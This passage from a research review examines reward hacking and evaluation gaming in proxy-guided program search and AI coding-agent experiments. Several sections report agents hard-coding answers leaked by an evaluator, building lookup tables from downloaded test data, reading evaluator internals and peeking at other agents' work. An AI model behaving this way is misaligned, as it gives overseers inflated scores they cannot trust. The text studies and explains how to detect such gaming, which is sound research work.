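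Requiring a correlation excludes proxies that never tracked the true metric, and comparing with the base policy excludes results that are merely mediocre. If the base policy picks a program at random, the made-up proxy with the bend leads to reward hacking at 100 candidates. The proxy with the bug never does, because the true score of its winner falls only to the average, not below it.

One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars influence the flow. The true reward is low total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary drivers, the two are correlated. When the researchers optimised the proxy, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic sped up while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 to −57.38 (in thousands). In all five of their test environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward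 under the base policy, but optimising the proxy made the true reward collapse.

Their remedy of penalising policies that stray from the base policy raised the traffic reward to −1.15, close to the −0.93 from training on the true reward. However, they reported results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a user couldn't identify that strength if the true metric were hidden.

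The ACIC 2016 searches may also be a case of reward hacking, since the proxy-guided runs seem to have ended below their starting program on the true metric. Whether they meet this definition depends on whether the proxy correlates with the true metric among candidates before any selection, and *InferenceEvolve* does not report that correlation.

### How far a correlation can carry a search

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, extend this work by asking how bad the true reward could be if the user knows only the correlation. Their result also applies to choosing a program. Let $p$ be the average rise in proxy score due to selection, in standard deviations. Let $D$ measure how far selection departs from a random choice: for each program, divide its probability of being chosen by its probability of being proposed, square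 the ratio, average over all proposals, and subtract 1. Then

$$\text{average rise in true score} \;\ge\; r\,p - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D-p^2}$$

also in standard deviations. The bound holds whatever the errors look like.

For best-of-$n$, $p$ is $m_n$ if proxy scores are normal, and $D$ is $n^2/(2n-1)-1$. As $n$ grows, $D$ grows much faster than $p$, so the bound eventually stops ruling out a fall below the average program. The table shows the largest number of candidates $n$ for which the bound still rules this out.

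| Correlation | Largest safe number of candidates |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 57 |
| 0.99 | About 1,070 |

For any larger number, some true metric with the same correlation falls so steeply among the highest proxy scores that selection does harm on average, as in the made-up example with the bend. Selection probably does less harm with most real metrics, but the correlation isn't enough to establish that.

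The table also assumes that all the candidates come from the source that was checked. A search that builds on its winners for 100 rounds can produce programs that the source would almost never have proposed. Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward is where the base policy never goes. Their method trains a policy against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. It gave better worst-case results than the earlier penalty, but the user still has to supply the correlation's value.

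### Re-measuring the correlation as the search moves

People who rely on correlations can reasonably reply that users can keep measuring them during the search by occasionally scoring some of the newest candidates on the true metric. If the correlation drops, users can stop the search or refit the proxy. Janus already refits its proxies after each batch of real results.

Detecting a drop in correlation is difficult because it takes many true evaluations. By Fisher's approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 between two checks, at the 5% level, requires about 30 independent programs per check. In the search for document identifiers, where a true evaluation took five hours, each check would take 150 hours. Three checks would take 450 hours, almost as long as the 500 hours needed to score all 100 candidates on the true metric.

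Range restriction can also make a proxy appear to be failing when it isn't. A drop in correlation from 0.8 to 0.37 may mean only that the candidates' scores have become more alike. The user can invert the range-restriction formula to correct for this, but the formula assumes that the relation is as linear, and the noise no larger, at high scores as elsewhere, which is what the user needs to check.

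Scoring only the current best program, to see whether its true score is still rising, takes far fewer evaluations. At one evaluation every five rounds, a 100-round search needs 20 evaluations, or 100 hours in the same example. This can reveal that the true score is falling, but not that the search has passed over better programs.

The user then has to decide when a fall in the true score is a reason to stop. Khalaf and colleagues argue that in best-of-n the true score has at most one turning point as the number of candidates grows, in which case the first real fall is the time to stop. This can't hold for every proxy, because if the true score rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases, it can also turn more than once as candidates are added. El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw such a second rise in numerical experiments with log-normal errors. The true metric may also be noisy, so a single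 lower score is weak evidence of a real fall.

Another option is to select less sharply. Khattar and colleagues drew at random among the 75 proposals, with better odds for higher scores, much as FunSearch picks parents. When the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, safe completion rose from 47.8% to 52.2%, and when it responded too weakly, from 48.7% to 53.0%. With noise in the predicted positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single setting was best for every kind of error, so finding a good one also requires true evaluations.

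For treatment effects in real data, the true metric can't be computed. Researchers can re-measure the correlation on a benchmark, but the search on the real data may produce different kinds of programs. Zhang and colleagues instead maintain many proxies and give more weight to those that agree with the rest, which doesn't require the true metric. This reduces the influence of a single outlying score. But they acknowledge that if most of the proxies share a flaw, the flawed ones will agree with each other and outweigh the sound ones.

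## When held-out results fall short: noise, overfitting or gaming

MLE-bench is a benchmark in which AI agents write machine-learning programs for past Kaggle competitions. In 2025, Toledo and colleagues ran searches on it that chose each final program by its validation score. They calculated that choosing by the test score, which no competitor sees in advance, would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. Longer searches could also end with worse programs. Overfitting was the usual explanation for both findings.

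Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reject that explanation in *AIRA2*. They argue that the validation scores were noisy, so the searches often kept programs that had scored well by luck. Toledo is also a lead author of *AIRA2*, so this is partly a group revising its own conclusion.

The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Noise requires more consistent scoring, and overfitting requires fresh cases or less feedback. Gaming, in which a program treats the scored cases specially, requires closing the loophole that allowed it.

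The 9-to-13-point gap doesn't by itself show overfitting, because choosing by test score also rewards luck on the test. Suppose a search produces 20 equally good programs, and chance alone gives their test scores a standard deviation of 3 points. Choosing by validation score would give an average test score, while choosing by test score would give one about 5.6 points higher. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, would produce a gap even if no program had overfitted.

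### Scoring every program the same way

In the older set-up, each agent scored its own programs with a validation split it chose and evaluation code it wrote, so a program could rank first because its split was easy.

A program could also come first because of a bug. One competition asked for predictions of which of two chatbots a user would prefer, or whether the user would call it a tie. An agent's code stored the right answers as text but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned a prediction error of zero, the best possible score, whatever the program predicted. A search that ranks programs by this score will keep that program at the top indefinitely.

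Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore split the labelled data once, at random, and used the same split for every program and every run:

- Agents see 80% of the data in full and train on it.
- The search score comes from another 10%. Agents never see these labels. A separate process runs each candidate and returns only its score.
- The last 10% determines the final choice. The search doesn't use it until the end.

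The researchers then scored the result on the competition's own test set. They ran searches with and without this protocol on 30 competitions, usually three times each, for 72 hours on eight GPUs. The table gives the average percentile rank, roughly the percentage of Kaggle leaderboard competitors the program would have beaten.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
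| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

The differences at 24 and 72 hours are 15.0 and 19.7 points, although the researchers' text reports the protocol's gains as 13.0 and 18.4. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points, so the benefit is well beyond chance. Most of it appears within the first three hours, which fits lucky splits and bugs that can mislead a search from the start better than overfitting that builds up slowly.

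The researchers also tested for overfitting. If programs had adapted to the search data, choosing the final program by its search score should have worked less well as the search went on. Instead, test performance kept rising, and choosing by the score on the untouched 10% made only a marginal difference. Choosing the program with the best test score would have added about 4 points, a gap small enough for luck on the test to explain.

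This is good evidence that the AIRA2 searches didn't overfit badly in 72 hours, but weaker evidence about the older searches. The protocol fixes the split, hides the labels, moves scoring outside the agent and separates the final choice from the search, all at once. Hiding labels should reduce overfitting as well as noise, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two affected the older searches. Hambardzumyan and colleagues accept that overfitting may become a problem when agents have more compute.

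The protocol also did not prevent gaming. The researchers ran the same system on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine-learning research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the winning code, they judged only six of the 11 wins legitimate. On FinQA, a question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table that matched test questions to their answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78. The answers to the held-out questions were public, so the held-out result did not fall short.

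### Programs that did worse on private cases

Other searches have produced programs that do fail on new cases, such as Gallego's GPU kernels with special code for the tested configurations. The programming-contest results from Pelleriti and colleagues are harder to interpret. In two extreme cases, one system gained 1,606 rating points and another lost 1,610 on the same problem.

Of the 30 combinations of search run and contest problem, nine improved on the private tests, nine got worse despite a better public score, and 12 didn't change. Six of the nine losses were 69 points or fewer, including two of only 1 and 3 points. The other three were 489, 1,610 and 1,995 points. The researchers write that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts, three did (on three of eight, three of nine and two of six problems).

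The researchers conclude that the choice of problem predicts overfitting better than the choice of search system. On one problem, for example, three of the four systems got worse. But if every pairing of system and problem had the same 30% chance of getting worse, a result like this would appear on at least one of the ten problems about half the time.

Private rescoring can show that an improvement didn't carry over. But with one private result per combination, it can't separate a small overfitting effect from luck. It also doesn't show whether a program treated the public cases specially. The losses of more than a thousand points are hard to explain by luck, but someone would have to read those programs to know what went wrong.

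Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, did read the programs. Their task came from an app that checks recitation of the Quran from memory. A program had to identify the verses in a noisy speech-recognition transcript, split it by verse, and reject recordings that weren't recitation. The score is the sum of the three kinds of error, so lower is better, and a blank program scores 2.0. Claude Code and Codex each ran the search three times.

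At first there was no held-out test, and the evaluator printed the correct verse numbers whenever a program made a mistake. Codex reached an average error of 0.007, compared with 0.078 for Claude Code, but reading the code was enough to show that this was gaming. Codex's final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program had an entry that mapped a single garbled transcript straight to its answer.

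The researchers then set aside 107 of the 258 recordings as a held-out test, stopped printing the right answers, told both agents about the test, and isolated the runs from each other. Before starting, they fixed three hypotheses:

- **Codex would have a much larger gap between training and held-out error.** It did, at 0.231 against 0.052.
- **Codex's lead would shrink or reverse on the held-out test.** The researchers call this half-confirmed. The lead disappeared, but not in the way they expected.
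- **Both agents would still improve greatly on the blank program.** They did. Held-out errors ranged from 0.079 to 0.588.

The result for the gap depends mostly on one recording. Only two held-out recordings weren't recitation, so failing to reject one of them adds 0.5 to a program's error. One Codex program made that mistake, and the table gives the average errors with and without the mistake.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
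|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Held-out error | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out error without the rejection part | 0.121 | 0.085 |
| Gap without the rejection part | 0.052 | 0.065 |

Without that one mistake, the gaps are nearly equal and Codex has the lower held-out error. The researchers had expected Codex's programs to transfer badly, but they transferred better than any others at identifying and splitting verses. Codex's extra effort on the training recordings seems to have been mostly wasted, but it did no harm.

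The hard-coded verse numbers also disappeared from Codex's programs. The researchers say they can't tell which of their four changes was responsible. The remaining gaps of 0.052 and 0.065 could be due to ordinary overfitting or to slightly harder held-out recordings, and one test set isn't enough to tell which.

### A gain of zero on 34 tasks

A harness is the code around a language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. Researchers have used program search to improve harnesses, often reporting results on the same tasks that guided the search. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead divided the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for evolving a harness, 10 for choosing the best version, and 34 for the held-out test.

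| Model | Initial harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% | 0.0 |

The researchers averaged two runs of 34 tasks, so one task in one run is worth about 1.5 points. A gain of 1.2 or a loss of 1.4 is about that size. A real improvement could also have gone unnoticed. If the two harnesses got different results on a tenth of the tasks in each run, the change in one model's two-run average would have a standard error of nearly 4 points.

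The researchers take the result as a sign of severe overfitting, but it could also mean that the search never found a better harness. When they evolved and tested the harness on all 89 tasks, with feedback from the tasks' own tests, the evolved harness solved 69.7% on average and the initial one 67.6%. If the search improves scores by only about two points on the tasks it uses, there is little improvement to lose on new tasks. To tell which explanation is right, we would need scores on the 45 training tasks from before and after the search.

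Luck can also be mistaken for progress when a program gets more attempts. In the same experiments, the researchers let the initial harness try each task five times and submit an attempt that passed the tests. It solved 82.0% of the tasks, about 14 points more than with one attempt, without any change to the harness. If a search is credited with the best of many attempts, the starting program should get the same number of attempts.

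### Improvements that carried over

Some searches do improve results on held-out cases. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) evolved the harness of Monet, a Salesforce agent. In one experiment, the search used 94 command-line tasks and the held-out test used 41 others. With Claude Opus 4.8, the unevolved harness solved 25 of the 41 and the evolved one solved 28, a gain of 7.3 percentage points.

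The evidence for that gain is thin. The researchers compared the harnesses with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where their results differ. They got a p-value of 0.45, which corresponds to five tasks gained and two lost. If the true effect is this size, a study would need about 240 held-out tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it.

With GPT-5.5 the gain was again three tasks, from 20 to 23. But the researchers counted infrastructure errors as failures, and the unevolved harness had three while the evolved one had only one. The gain could disappear if the unevolved harness would have solved the three tasks it lost to these errors.

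Infrastructure had an even larger effect on four other versions of the harness. They were first run on the held-out tasks while the computing service was unreliable, and each had between 12 and 17 errors. Rerunning the affected tasks raised their scores to between 24 and 27. These gains of five to ten tasks are larger than the three-task improvement the experiment was meant to measure.

The score on the training tasks used for screening rose from 50.5% to 100%. The researchers compare that 100% with the 68.3% on held-out tasks and conclude that the search overfitted. Comparing improvements is fairer because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. The score rose 49.5 points on the training tasks and 7.3 on the held-out ones. Even this comparison is rough, because the search kept changing which training tasks it used. Most of the training improvement probably didn't transfer, but the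 small improvement on held-out tasks may still be real.

Zhang and colleagues had a much clearer success with WebArena-Infinity, where an agent operates web applications such as Gmail and PayPal. The search used 300 invented tasks scored by a language model, and the held-out test used 1,260 real tasks with fixed checks. Success on the held-out tasks rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, with every attempt that broke the rules counted as a failure. Neither luck nor overfitting to the invented tasks could produce such a large gain on so many new ones. Monet began as a coding agent, so its browser harness probably had a lot of room to improve.

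Borthwick (2026), in *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution*, looked for a decline during the search itself. The searches evolved agents to write data-science code, with only 100 training examples, and to find scientific papers, with only 66. Overfitting would have been easy, because the model that wrote the agents could see the right answers for the training examples. But the searches scored agents on a fresh random batch of examples each round, and the instructions included three reminders that the aim was to do well on unseen problems.

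Borthwick measured held-out scores at five points in each of four runs: the starting agent, the agent from round 2, the leaders after rounds 6 and 11, and the final winner. The score rose at every step in every run. The held-out sets were fairly large, with 900 and 267 problems. For an agent that solves 85% of 900 problems, the standard error is about 1.2 points, compared with about 7 points for DarwinX's 41 tasks.

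These results rule out overfitting severe enough to outweigh the improvements between those points, but not milder overfitting, in which training scores rise faster than held-out ones. The cost per problem also rose at every step, so the agents may have improved partly by spending more on model calls, which could hide some overfitting. The runs were short too, at 14 to 23 rounds, and a typical training example came up only three to five times.

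### Telling the causes apart

The three causes predict different results when researchers run further checks on a disappointing program.

| Check | Noise | Overfitting | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the program on the original cases | Score changes | Score holds | Score holds |
| Run it on several fresh sets of similar cases | Results scatter around the rerun score | Results are consistently lower | Results are consistently lower, unless the fresh cases are public or predictable |
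| Continue the search and track held-out scores | They level off, or fall if a scoring bug wins | They lag further behind the search score and may fall | They lag behind once special cases appear |
| Hide the labels and the evaluator's code | Little change | Shortfall usually shrinks | Shortfall shrinks or disappears |
| Read the code | Nothing unusual, or a scoring bug | Often nothing unusual | Special treatment of scored cases |

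The simplest check, though often forgotten, is to rerun the program on the original cases. Suppose a program scored 80 during the search and 74 on the held-out test. If reruns on the original cases give 73, 75 and 74, the 80 was a lucky measurement. If they give 80 every time and fresh sets give about 74, the program has overfitted. This takes more than one fresh set, because a single set may be harder than the original cases.

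This check also clarifies the argument about MLE-bench. If the cases are fixed and the program always gives the same output, its score can't change on a rerun. A program that wins by luck therefore wins because it happens to suit those cases, which is a form of overfitting. When agents choose their own splits, the luck comes from the split and disappears on the next split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues are right to separate these two kinds of luck, but with either kind the search has selected a program for its luck.

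A decline in held-out scores over a longer search is compatible with noise as well as overfitting. Suppose one program in 200 contains a scoring bug that gives it a perfect result. A search of 20 programs has about a 10% chance of producing such a program, and a search of 500 has about a 92% chance. Held-out scores would therefore tend to fall as the search got longer, even though no program had adapted to the cases.

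Search scores can still show which attempts to inspect. In the first recitation experiment, Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 attempts. At attempt 13, Codex's error was between 0.026 and 0.044, only modestly better than Claude Code's. Codex then made up to 17 more attempts and reduced its error to between 0.005 and 0.010, largely by adding special cases.

Researchers get the best evidence about cause by varying what information the search can access, one change at a time. Ai and colleagues come close to this by comparing searches with and without access to the evaluator's code. Askarbekuly and colleagues propose a follow-up that varies only whether the agents know about the held-out test. Testing every combination of their four changes would take 16 set-ups, or 96 runs with two agents and three runs per agent in each set-up. Reversing one change at a time would add only 24 runs to those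 they already have, each lasting no more than an hour.

The restriction on what agents can access also has to be enforced. In an early attempt at the second recitation experiment, a Codex run used the project's shared version history to read old logs and another agent's unfinished solution. In another attempt, the held-out file was visible to Claude Code. Nobody had told the agents to avoid this material. The researchers discarded both runs and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project without the held-out data.

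Reading the code is the most direct way to find gaming, and it can be partly automated. Verse numbers in the recitation task have six digits, so a short script could count them in each final program. But the script would miss special cases that contain no verse number. One Codex program, for example, merged two parts of a transcript only when certain words were absent, a rule that fitted a single recording.

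Reviewing an agent's actions as well as its code can reveal gaming. On WebArena-Infinity, the unevolved Monet seemed to solve 53.0% of the tasks. An automatic check, followed by a language model's review, found that many of these successes relied on forbidden shortcuts, such as reading the evaluator's internal data. Excluding them lowered the score to 43.5%. The evolved harness lost only 1.4 points in the same audit, so comparing the unaudited scores would have understated the improvement.

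Sometimes the fault is in the data. In the recitation study, both agents independently flagged the same training recording as probably mislabelled and declined to fit their programs to it. The researchers rechecked the recording and confirmed that it was mislabelled.
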